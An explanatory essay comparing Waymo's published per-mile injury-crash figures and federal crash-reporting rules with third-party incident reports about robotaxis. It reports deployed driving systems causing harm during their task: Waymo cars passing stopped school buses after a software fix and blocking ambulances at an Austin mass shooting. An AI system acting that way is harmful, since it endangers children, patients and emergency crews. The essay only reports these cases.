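# Third-party incident reports and developers' per-mile safety figures as evidence about a deployed AI

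## How the two kinds of evidence are produced

A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver. Its software, an automated driving system (ADS), does all the driving within set conditions, such as the streets of one city, and nobody has to watch the road. When a company such as Waymo puts robotaxis on public roads, two kinds of evidence about their safety build up. The company publishes developer aggregate figures, which are rates for its whole fleet, such as injury crashes per million miles, and compares them with the rates of human drivers. People outside the company publish third-party incident reports, which are records of single events, such as a bystander's video or a fire department's log.

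Third-party incident reports and developers' per-mile figures can support opposite conclusions about a fleet's safety. In September 2026, Waymo estimated that its cars had prevented 841 injury-causing crashes over about 270 million miles (Waymo, 2026). Seven weeks later, International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) described a federal investigation into nearly 2,900 Waymo cars. The company had changed its software to stop the cars from illegally passing stopped school buses, but reports of them doing so continued. Regulators, cities and riders then have to decide whether to restrict, admit or ride in cars that have good per-mile figures but are also the subject of such reports.

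Incident reports and per-mile safety figures can both be true. A car that drives past a stopped bus without hitting anyone has not crashed, so a crash rate doesn't count the event.

### The parts of a per-mile figure

A rate is a count divided by exposure, the amount of opportunity for the event to happen. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles in a year and has 4 crashes that injure someone. The count is 4, the exposure (or denominator) is 2 million miles, and the rate is 2 injury crashes per million miles. To judge that rate, the company needs a benchmark, which is the crash rate of human drivers. If human drivers in the same city have 5 injury crashes per million miles, they would have had 10 over the same distance, so the company can report a 60% reduction.

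A count as small as four crashes can vary a lot by chance. A confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. By the usual method for counts, the 95% interval for this fleet runs from about 0.5 to 5.1 crashes per million miles. That range just includes the human rate of 5, so the 60% difference could be due to chance. If the fleet drove 20 million miles and had 40 crashes, the rate would still be 2, but the interval would narrow to between 1.4 and 2.7, and chance would no longer be a good explanation for the difference.

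The base rate is how often the same event happens with ordinary human drivers under the same conditions. For injury crashes in the example, it is the benchmark of 5 per million. For many other events, nobody has measured it. Someone who watches a video of a robotaxi running a red light would need to know how often human drivers run that light, and that figure is usually not available.

Selection bias is the distortion that arises when recorded events differ from unrecorded ones. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has 4 crashes and human drivers have 10 over the same distance. Bystanders film 3 of the robotaxi crashes, because a driverless car in trouble is a novelty, but only 1 of the human crashes. Anyone judging by the videos would conclude that the robotaxis are more dangerous, although they crash less often. The error comes from a difference in capture probability, the chance that an event ends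 up in a given record, which is 75% for the robotaxi crashes and 10% for the human ones.

On its safety page, Waymo reports 0.71 injury crashes per million miles over 220.6 million driverless miles up to March 2026, against a benchmark of 3.91. That is about 157 crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 860 expected at the benchmark rate. The crash count comes from reports that Waymo must file with the government, and the mileage comes from Waymo itself. The benchmark is based on state records of crashes and miles driven, and Waymo raises it because, by a federal estimate, people never report 32% of injury crashes to the police.

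The human benchmark strongly affects the size of the reduction, even though it appears in the fine print. Waymo's rate is similar in Phoenix (0.57) and San Francisco (0.70), but the human rate is 2.03 in Phoenix and 7.25 in San Francisco. Waymo's reduction is therefore 72% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco, and the difference comes entirely from the human rate.

### From the street to the public record

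At 3:46 one morning in September 2026, a passenger car rear-ended a Waymo car stopped at a red light in Atlanta. A passenger in the Waymo alleged a moderate injury. Waymo filed a short account of the crash with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. NHTSA releases such accounts in monthly data files, without the day or the street. The Machine Record, a public incident database, then published a page about the crash titled *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Waymo wrote the description on that page, though the page looks like an outsider's report.

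Other incidents reach the public without passing through the company at all. The sources that carry them differ mostly in how systematically they record.

Bystanders' recordings are the least systematic, because they depend on someone being there, filming, and thinking the clip worth posting. In June 2025, Tesla had about a dozen robotaxis in Austin, each with a human observer in the front seat, and Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) was already covering their traffic violations and the regulator's response. New robotaxis attract more cameras than the same number of ordinary cabs. A clip can establish that something happened, sometimes better than any written account, but it can't show how often it happens, since few people post rides on which nothing went wrong.

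Journalists choose more deliberately which incidents to log. Hawkins (2026), for example, selects events for *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* because they are worrying. Lambert (2026) uses a stricter rule in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. Tesla withholds the crash description from nearly all the reports it files on its driver-assistance software, but the city, month, vehicle and time stamp remain visible. Lambert converts the time stamp to local time, compares it with the time of a fatal crash that police gave in local news reports, and checks that the city and vehicle match. Other people can repeat this procedure and catch mistakes in it, but it finds only deaths that a local newsroom covered.

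Institutional records come from organisations that record events routinely, whether or not anyone finds them interesting. A camera on a school bus films whatever passes the bus, and a dispatch log notes what delayed a fire engine. Because the camera also films human drivers, its footage can supply a base rate, which a bystander's clip almost never does. Institutional records also capture problems that crash counts miss, since a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine may do serious harm without hitting anything. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the head of NHTSA spoke of a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars getting in the way of emergency vehicles. The weakness of these records is their coverage, since they exist only where someone has fitted a camera or kept a log.

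Public incident databases collect reports from the other sources and put them in a common format. This makes the reports easier to search, but a database cannot be more complete than the material it receives, and some of that material is never published. Entries may have very different origins, such as a company's legal filing or a news story about a video.

### The Standing General Order

The main national record of robotaxi crashes in the United States is a mixed source because companies write the reports and the government publishes them. NHTSA has required these reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order (SGO). The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It applies to companies the agency names (106 by May 2026) and covers both ADS and Level 2 driver assistance, in which software steers and controls speed while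 a human must supervise.

Under the order, a crash is any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes or allegedly causes damage, injury or death. A company's vehicle can count as involved without touching anything if someone alleges that its driving contributed to another vehicle's crash. The order applies if the system was on, or someone tried to switch it on, at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. The company must therefore still report a crash if the system handed control back to a human ten seconds before impact.

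The deadline for reporting a crash depends on its severity. Five-day reports are due five calendar days after the company has notice of the crash, and monthly reports are due on the 15th of the following month.

| Most serious feature of the crash | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an air bag deployment, or a strike of a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five days | Five days |
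| A vehicle needs a tow | Five days | No report |
| Damage probably above $1,000 | Monthly | No report |
| Damage probably $1,000 or less, but the ADS vehicle hit another vehicle or an object, or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly | No report |
| Damage probably $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the ADS vehicle | No report | No report |

The Atlanta crash went into a monthly report because nobody went to hospital. Another September crash in The Machine Record, in Los Angeles, fell under the five-day rule. An SUV crossed three lanes at high speed and hit a Waymo car head-on, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with alleged serious injuries. The reporting rules and Waymo's published crash rate both cover crashes regardless of fault.

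The last row of the table means that the injury counts can miss some minor injuries. If a car bumps a stationary robotaxi from behind, does $600 of damage, and leaves a passenger with a sore neck but no need to go to a hospital, the order's wording does not require the company to report the crash. Waymo's safety page states that the order covers every crash with an injury, which is not quite right, although Waymo may well report such cases anyway. If it doesn't, its injury rate would look lower than it is, though probably only slightly.

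Under the federal reporting order, notice of a crash can come from any source in any form, including media reports. The company must file a report even if it hasn't checked the facts or disputes them. A bystander's video on the local news can therefore start the five-day filing period. The crash then enters the federal files, and from there it can enter the count behind Waymo's published rate, so third-party reports of crashes can affect the developer's own figures. This link doesn't exist for events without an impact, because the order doesn't require reports of near misses.

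Companies that fail to report fully or truthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency checks police reports, news stories and consumer complaints for crashes that companies should have reported. The agency does not verify each report before publishing it. Companies may also ask to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions its system was built for, and the narrative of what happened.

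The 2025 amendment reduced the reporting burden on companies. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, described it as one of the first steps in a federal plan to speed up the development of automated vehicles. NHTSA abolished a one-day deadline, told companies to stop filing duplicate reports of the same crash and introduced the $1,000 threshold. The agency wanted to filter out many of the incidents in which another vehicle hits a stationary ADS car, which had been common. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation*, reviewed 1,493 ADS crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 for NHTSA. Among cars and other light vehicles, the other vehicle struck the ADS vehicle in 285 of 303 same-direction sideswipes and in 191 of 201 backing crashes. Total crash counts from before and after June 2025 use different definitions of a reportable crash.

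NHTSA does not collect mileage or each company's fleet size under the order, because it designed the order to give early warning of defects. Espeland's data include 148 light-vehicle crashes for 2022 and 495 for 2024. Driverless services were expanding over those years, so the counts alone don't show whether the average mile became safer or more dangerous.

### Why ADS and Level 2 figures mean different things

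The crash rate of an ADS describes the software, since nobody else is driving. (The order's definition also includes Level 3 systems, which can ask a human to take over; robotaxis are Level 4 and don't need one.) The crash rate of a Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), describes the software and a human together. The human may catch the software's mistakes, or may stop paying attention because it makes so few. The human also chooses when to switch it on, and many people will do so on easier roads. A low rate could therefore come from good software, alert drivers or easy miles, and readers can't tell which from the rate alone.

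The crash counts also differ in quality. A robotaxi operator generally has detailed sensor data from its own cars. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically will therefore file more reports than one that waits for complaints, even if its cars crash no more often. This could help explain Lambert's finding that Tesla files roughly 85% of all Level 2 reports, and Lambert allows that Tesla probably also has the most driver-assistance miles. The 85% therefore doesn't measure how dangerous Tesla's system is, though neither explanation shows that the system is safe.

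Tesla now has both ADS and Level 2 products. On September 3, 2026, it began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). A crash rate for "Tesla" could refer to that car or to millions of privately owned ones with a person at the wheel. Under earlier versions of the order, some companies misclassified Level 2 systems as ADS and ADS as Level 2 in their filings, and NHTSA is still working with them to correct the records.

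## The case for relying mainly on per-mile figures

People who rely mainly on per-mile figures argue that policy should depend on how often a fleet hurts people compared with the drivers it replaces, and that only a rate measures this. Waymo's safety researchers, including Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and Trent Victor, have made this case most fully. They have an obvious interest in the conclusion, but most of their argument does not depend on who makes it.

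Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, start from existing road deaths. In 2024, 39,345 people died on US roads, about 108 a day. If robotaxis crash less than human drivers, delaying them means the "continual accumulation of that safety burden". On its safety page, Waymo also cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

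### Safe fleets also produce alarming videos

Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week. At its latest rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, its cars are in about 140 injury crashes a year, 82% fewer than the nearly 800 that human drivers would have over the same distance. That is still an injury crash every two or three days that someone could film. If the fleet doubles, the number of crashes will double, even if the cars drive as safely as before.

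Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet expanded, while the rate per mile fell. Raw counts also mix serious crashes with trivial ones. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of the Waymo collisions reported to NHTSA changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. News coverage adds to the distortion. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* points out that any robotaxi crash is big news, while US police receive reports of more than 15,000 crashes of human-driven cars every day.

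Flattering videos can't establish how safe a fleet is any more than frightening ones can. Waymo, for example, has released clips of its cars avoiding collisions, including one in which a car stops for a pedestrian who runs out from behind a parked vehicle.

Some doctors make a similar case from public health, and Waymo (2026) refers to medical professionals who regard its record as a public health breakthrough. Doctors are used to judging a treatment by comparing treated and untreated patients, because even a very good treatment harms some people. Airbags have also harmed some people. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that airbags killed 320 people up to the start of 2009, and that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives in the United States between 1975 and 2017. The individual deaths were worth studying because engineers redesigned airbags to reduce the risks, but a list of those deaths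 could not have shown that airbags saved lives overall.

### How Waymo calculates its figures

Waymo's calculation starts with driverless miles. "We know exactly when and where they drove," Kusano said of the company's cars in an interview for *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (Turnbull, 2026). Waymo publishes the mileage for each city and for each grid square of about half a square mile. The comparison covers only surface streets because Waymo has driven too little on freeways.

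Waymo starts with the crashes it reports under the Standing General Order and removes those in which nothing touched its car and those in which its car was legally parked, because police databases don't count such vehicles as having crashed. It sorts the rest by outcome. The widest category includes any crash in which someone reports an injury, whether inside or outside the Waymo car. Other categories cover crashes in which an airbag deployed and crashes with a serious injury or worse.

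Waymo requests the police report on every crash that it lists as serious or fatal in its own filing, and counts it as a serious-injury crash only if the police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. A human driver's crash enters the benchmark on the police record alone. This difference can only lower Waymo's count, because a crash that Waymo reported as moderate is left out even if the police rated it as serious. Waymo also leaves a crash out while it waits for the police report.

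*Benchmarks for retrospective automated driving system crash rate analysis*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, uses police-reported crashes to estimate how often human drivers crash. Waymo divides these crashes by state estimates of miles driven, counting only passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where it operates.

The benchmark counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles is no worse than either driver, but comparing it with one crash in 200 miles would make it look twice as bad. Nationally, human drivers had 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022.

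Waymo then adjusts for where its cars drive. If a city's human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown, the city's average is 3. A robotaxi fleet that does half its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 4, the rate human drivers would have on the same mix of streets. Waymo (2025) reports that this adjustment, introduced in October 2024, raised the injury benchmark from 2.97 to 3.84, or 29%, and the airbag benchmark by 18%.

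The location adjustment helps Waymo, but omitting it would be a mistake, and it doesn't always favor the developer. Scanlon and colleagues note that one robotaxi service did its early testing in parts of San Francisco with lower crash rates than the county as a whole. A fair benchmark for those areas would have been lower than the county's.

### How much the correction for unreported crashes matters

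Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68 to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report. This raises the human benchmark from about 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles.

Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The correction has a larger effect on the number of crashes prevented. Waymo's estimate would fall from 841 to a little over 500, because about 330 of those are crashes that human drivers would not have reported to the police.

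The 32% is a national estimate based on police reports, insurance data and a telephone survey. Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ from city to city, and that it can't easily calculate a confidence interval for the correction. The intervals around its injury figures therefore account for chance variation in the number of crashes but not for any error in the 32%.

Airbag deployments offer a check, because Waymo applies no such correction to them. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, the same reduction as for injuries. Airbag deployments also don't depend on anyone saying they are hurt. Human drivers probably fail to report some of these crashes too, which would make the true reduction larger.

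### The September 2026 results

The newest release covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The table's reductions without the correction and its serious-crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Reduction without the correction | Serious-injury crashes, observed / expected |
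|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 74% | 3 / 58 |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 58% | 1 / 9.5 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 85% | 2 / 32.6 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 49% | 0 / 10.1 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 76% | 0 / 3.6 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 81% | 0 / 1.9 |

The overall injury rate is based on about 183 crashes. By the exact Poisson method that Waymo uses, the 95% interval runs from 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles, a reduction of 79% to 85%. Even in Los Angeles, which has the weakest result, the interval for the reduction without the correction runs from about 34% to 61%, so chance alone is not a good explanation.

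Missing crashes are not a good explanation either. Waymo's rate would match the uncorrected human benchmark only if the company had left out more than 500 injury crashes, nearly three for every one it filed.

Waymo had three serious-injury crashes against an expected 58, a reduction of 95%, with an interval from about 85% to 99%. If its stricter counting rule had excluded two other crashes, adding them back would still leave a reduction of 91%. The figures for individual cities are much weaker evidence. Atlanta's 100% reduction means there were no serious crashes where human drivers would have had about two, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have none about 15% of the time.

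Rates can also show where the improvement comes from. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. It had 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians, compared with 93 for human drivers, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, including those in which another driver hit the Waymo car.

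### How the estimate has changed since 2023

The first of these comparisons, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), had far less data, covering 7.14 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The injury rate in its abstract, 0.41 per million miles, corresponds to about three crashes. Waymo (2023) announced reductions of 85% in injury crashes and 57% in police-reported crashes, but the published paper put them at 80% and 55%. With so few injury crashes, one more would account for the five-point change in the injury figure.

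In 2025, Kusano and others extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. According to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, and injuries in single-vehicle crashes also fell significantly. *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, took Waymo's crash count as known and treated the human baseline as difficult to estimate. It reported 13 airbag crashes over 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco, compared with the 78 expected from human drivers.

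During 2026, Waymo's mileage rose from 170 million to 271 million, and the reduction in injury crashes stayed at 82% in all three releases. This stability supports the estimate, because a result that depended on a few lucky months would probably have changed as the miles accumulated. Waymo (2026) quotes Carol Flannagan, a professor at the University of Michigan's transportation research institute, who says that the consistency across locations supports the conclusions. Consistency is weaker evidence that the benchmark is accurate, because an error in the 32% correction would affect every release in the same way.

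### What the argument assumes

The case for per-mile figures depends on complete crash counts. Waymo's cars carry sensors that detect even light contact, and the company risks fines if it fails to report, so large omissions are unlikely. Deciding what counts as an injury crash still takes judgement. Until October 2024, Waymo left out crashes in which someone alleged an injury of unknown severity. It then reviewed the crash narratives and added four older cases. It also added a crash in which a minibike tumbled into the path of a Waymo car after its rider had fallen off and been hurt. Waymo thanked two outsiders, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, for feedback that led to some of the changes in that release. They were able to give this feedback because Waymo publishes the identifier of every crash it counts.

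The benchmark also has to be fair. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in the area, including drunk, speeding and distracted ones. This is the right comparison for a city that wants to know what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional driver needs a different benchmark, but Waymo says there are no public data for calculating one across a wide range of outcomes. Waymo also cannot adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, because the public mileage data are annual averages.

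Empty cars complicate the comparison further. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Waymo replies that its injury count includes people outside the car and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. This is a good reply, because the reduction in airbag crashes is similar to the reduction in injuries.

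Empty miles matter more to the choice of denominator. If half of all Waymo's miles were empty, it would have about 1.3 injury crashes for every million miles driven with a passenger aboard. That would be about 65% below the benchmark if the passenger would otherwise have driven, since private cars rarely travel empty. If the passenger would otherwise have taken a human-driven taxi, the gap would be closer to the published 82%, because taxis also drive empty between fares.

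Using the figures to judge future robotaxi rides assumes that past performance is a guide to the current software. Waymo pools every software version since 2020, so a fault in a recent update would barely change an average over 271 million miles. Readers can make a rough check by subtracting the totals in one data release from those in the next. Between March and June 2026, Waymo added 50.7 million miles and about 26 injury crashes, or roughly 0.5 per million miles, slightly lower than its long-run rate.

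The remaining assumption is that the outcomes being measured cover the harms people care about. Turnbull's column sets Waymo's figures beside reports from Atlanta of cars that passed stopped school buses, drove into active crime scenes and stranded passengers in floodwater. Injury rates leave out such events when nobody is hurt. Waymo also doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes, because it hasn't yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

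### What a sound study has to disclose

Because per-mile figures depend so much on these choices, their supporters have tried to agree on rules for producing them. In January 2024, researchers from universities, insurers, robotaxi companies and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, met for two days. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) sets out the result, a checklist for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. According to IIHS's *Researchers collaborate on best practices for automation research* (2024), the checklist is also meant to help readers judge the quality of studies.

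Under the checklist, a study has to define crashes the same way for the automated fleet and the human drivers. It also has to match their driving by place, road type and operating conditions, and use the same unit for both rates. A reader can check this only if the study discloses which crashes it counted and excluded, where the miles came from, and how it adjusted the benchmark.

The checklist also recommends using crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. Suppose one fleet has a crash every 1 million miles where human drivers have one every 750,000, and another has a crash every 500,000 miles where human drivers have one every 250,000. Both fleets go 250,000 miles further between crashes than human drivers do, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

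Outside the industry, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) also ranks studies with an exposure denominator above incident reports as comparative evidence, with the same caveat that their validity depends on the benchmark. Waymo's disclosure is good by these standards. The company offers its mileage, crash list and benchmark data for download, and its researchers, some of whom helped write the checklist, published an assessment of their own method against it.

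More data also give a company more chances to select a favourable result. It could examine many outcomes, cities and periods, wait until one comparison looks good, and publish that one. Scanlon and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers publish their benchmarks early, ideally before the fleet has driven many miles, and fix the reporting period before the analysis.

In June 2025, Waymo removed police-reported crashes from its safety page, though readers can still download the figures. Waymo explained that California police records miss many crashes with only property damage, which is a reasonable objection. But police-reported crashes had also shown a much smaller reduction than injury crashes in the 2023 study, and an IIHS study from July 2026 found a 68% reduction in police-reportable crashes. Someone who reads only Waymo's page now sees the larger reductions.

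Outsiders can't make the comparison for most other fleets. According to Scanlon and colleagues, Waymo was the only company that had released enough public data for a rigorous analysis as of December 2025. The federal files don't include mileage, so a regulator who accepted only per-mile figures would have almost no evidence about another company's robotaxis when they arrived.

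## The case for giving incident reports heavy weight

Incident reports start to appear as soon as a fleet is on the road, whether or not its operator publishes mileage. Some researchers, journalists and city officials would give them heavy weight even for Waymo, which has released more data than its rivals. The fullest case comes from Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argues that a robotaxi should drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human would in each situation. A good average doesn't excuse a failure in a clear-cut case, just as a driver with a clean record still gets a ticket for passing a stopped school bus.

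Koopman also predicts that people will compare robotaxis with human drivers incident by incident because society will demand it, though he concedes that this isn't the best method on purely utilitarian grounds. This is a forecast about public opinion, and it could be right even if incident reports were poor evidence of risk.

### Where the critics differ

Some critics doubt the per-mile figures themselves. Zipper (2026), in the Bloomberg article *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, quotes Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan. Liu says he has seen no unbiased, transparent analysis of the subject and objects that Waymo controls which information it shares. Waymo responds by pointing to the data it publishes. Liu also thinks it is unfair to compare Waymo's miles with ordinary human driving, because Waymo drives mostly on streets with speed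 limits of 35 mph or less. Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways, which partly answers this objection.

Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser who now heads a robotics center at George Mason University, raises a different doubt, about the people who help the cars remotely. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 of them on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars. If they prevent some crashes, Waymo's crash rate reflects their work as well as the software's. That matters little to a city as long as the staffing stays the same, but it matters when forecasting the safety of a much larger fleet. Waymo points to an outside audit that found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. US Senator Markey (2026) found that standards and qualifications for this work vary widely between companies.

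Other critics accept the figures, at least for the sake of argument, but find them too narrow. Zipper points out that pleasant, affordable robotaxis could increase total driving. If they crashed 20% less per mile but driving rose by 30%, there would be 4% more crashes (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). That result depends on the example's small safety gain. With Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes, driving would have to more than quintuple before injury crashes rose.

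The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies to Zipper that Waymo's cars have an 80% to 90% lower risk of serious crashes. This is a good answer to doubts about how often the cars crash, but city and emergency officials are mostly concerned with events that a crash rate leaves out.

### One recording can refute a claim

A single incident can disprove a universal claim. If a company claims that its cars always stop at red lights, one verified recording of a car running a red light while the software was driving refutes the claim, regardless of how many miles the fleet has driven or how it compares with a benchmark. A bystander's clip becomes much stronger evidence once the company or a public agency confirms that it is genuine and that the software was driving.

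The usual reply is that a video shows a failure can happen, but not how often. Companies also rarely make universal claims. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as confident that the company's performance around school buses is "superior to human drivers". One video of a violation can't refute that comparison, because human drivers commit the same violation.

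A recording is better evidence of how often failures happen if someone knows how many encounters the camera covered. Suppose a company claims at most one failure in 100,000 encounters, and a fixed camera records a failure among the first 1,000. If the claim were true, the camera would have had at most about a 1% chance of recording a failure, so the recording is strong evidence against the claim. If a bystander posts a video of the same failure, nobody knows how many uneventful encounters went unfilmed, so nobody can do this calculation.

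Koopman's best example is Waymo's failed attempt to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses. Waymo changed its software in late 2025 and issued a recall in December, but bus cameras in Austin kept recording violations. Those recordings were enough to show that the problem remained. Koopman goes further and describes the failed repairs as a collapse of Waymo's whole safety argument, since they had passed the company's testing. The failures are a good reason to distrust Waymo's next announcement of a school bus repair, but they are weaker evidence about its driving in general, because its injury crash rate stayed low over the same period.

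### Every car runs the same software

Robotaxis in a fleet share their software, so a fault in one car is probably present in the others, whereas one human driver running a red light reveals little about other drivers. NHTSA reasoned this way in 2025 when it began investigating how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses. Based on one recorded incident and the fleet's roughly 2 million miles of driving a week, the agency judged that similar incidents had very probably happened already.

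A large fleet also meets rare situations often. Suppose a fault appears only with a layout of traffic cones that a car meets once in a million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 83 years, but a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would meet it about four times a week. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because their software could let them enter a closed freeway construction zone (NHTSA, 2026).

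Shared software can also make many cars fail at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and many Waymo cars stopped where they were, jamming major intersections. The annual rate of stalls would be the same whether fifty cars stalled on fifty different days, which would be a nuisance, or all in one evening, which could cut off a neighborhood from fire engines.

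But shared software also makes repairs easier. One update can remove a fault from every car, while nobody can quickly retrain every human driver. The same software doesn't fail in the same way everywhere, because a failure may need a particular combination of light, traffic and road layout. One recording therefore justifies a search for similar cases but doesn't show how many there are. NHTSA also needed to know Waymo's mileage to judge that earlier school bus incidents were likely.

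Waymo's long-run average pools old and new software, so Koopman suggests in Zipper's article that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. This would make the record more relevant but much smaller. In the 50.7 million miles that Waymo added between March and June 2026, human drivers would have had only about 11 serious-injury crashes, which is enough to detect a very large improvement but not a modest one.

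### The blocked ambulances in Austin

The first emergency call about a mass shooting in downtown Austin came in at 1:58 a.m. on March 1, 2026. Four people died, including the gunman, and 15 others were injured. About eight minutes after the call, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street in front of an ambulance, which had to take another route.

A bystander's video of the car spread widely. Waymo told CBS News that the car had begun a U-turn to clear the way and that a nearby officer had helped (*Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*). The company said the episode lasted less than three minutes. The county's emergency medical service confirmed that the car had briefly blocked one ambulance, but told Axios that this had not significantly affected patient care (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026).

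Officials described a larger problem at a city committee meeting on April 29, which The Austin Chronicle covered. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances and found four or five Waymo cars stacked at an intersection, with ambulances backing up behind them. Firefighters and police tried for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light, to wave the cars on. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote staff. City staff expect companies to keep their cars about 1,000 feet from a major emergency, but the zone that night was much smaller.

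The bystander's video captured only one of these cars. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, lists the events as a single incident, so counting its entries would understate how many cars were involved. Waymo's crash rate leaves out the blockages because the cars didn't hit anything.

Similar problems have occurred outside Austin. At the same meeting, a police lieutenant said automated cars had been struggling with officers' directions since July 2023. In Dallas, a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo car out of the way of emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion, as DeLatte (2026) reported in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) described new state rules requiring operators to have emergency response plans. In a July letter to developers,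 NHTSA (2026) rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the cars' failure to respond properly a "functional insufficiency".

These events show that a crash rate is an incomplete measure of safety, but not how much harm it misses. Austin's public dashboard had logged 248 incidents involving automated vehicles since 2023, but the city doesn't verify them, and they range from collisions to stalled cars. Human drivers also block ambulances, so comparing them with robotaxis would require each group's number of blockages per emergency scene encountered.

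The officials' view that patients came to no harm also covered only the first blockage, on Nueces Street, not the later ambulance delays. Paige Ellis, a council member, thinks such a delay will eventually kill someone. Hundreds of prevented injury crashes may well outweigh a few delays, as supporters of per-mile figures can argue, but nobody can compare the two until someone has measured the delays.

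### Who has a stake in the evidence

Waymo benefits if people believe its cars are safe, whereas a passer-by with a phone usually doesn't. The case of Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, shows why this matters. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath a Cruise car. The car then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet to the curb. According to Zipper, California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the event.

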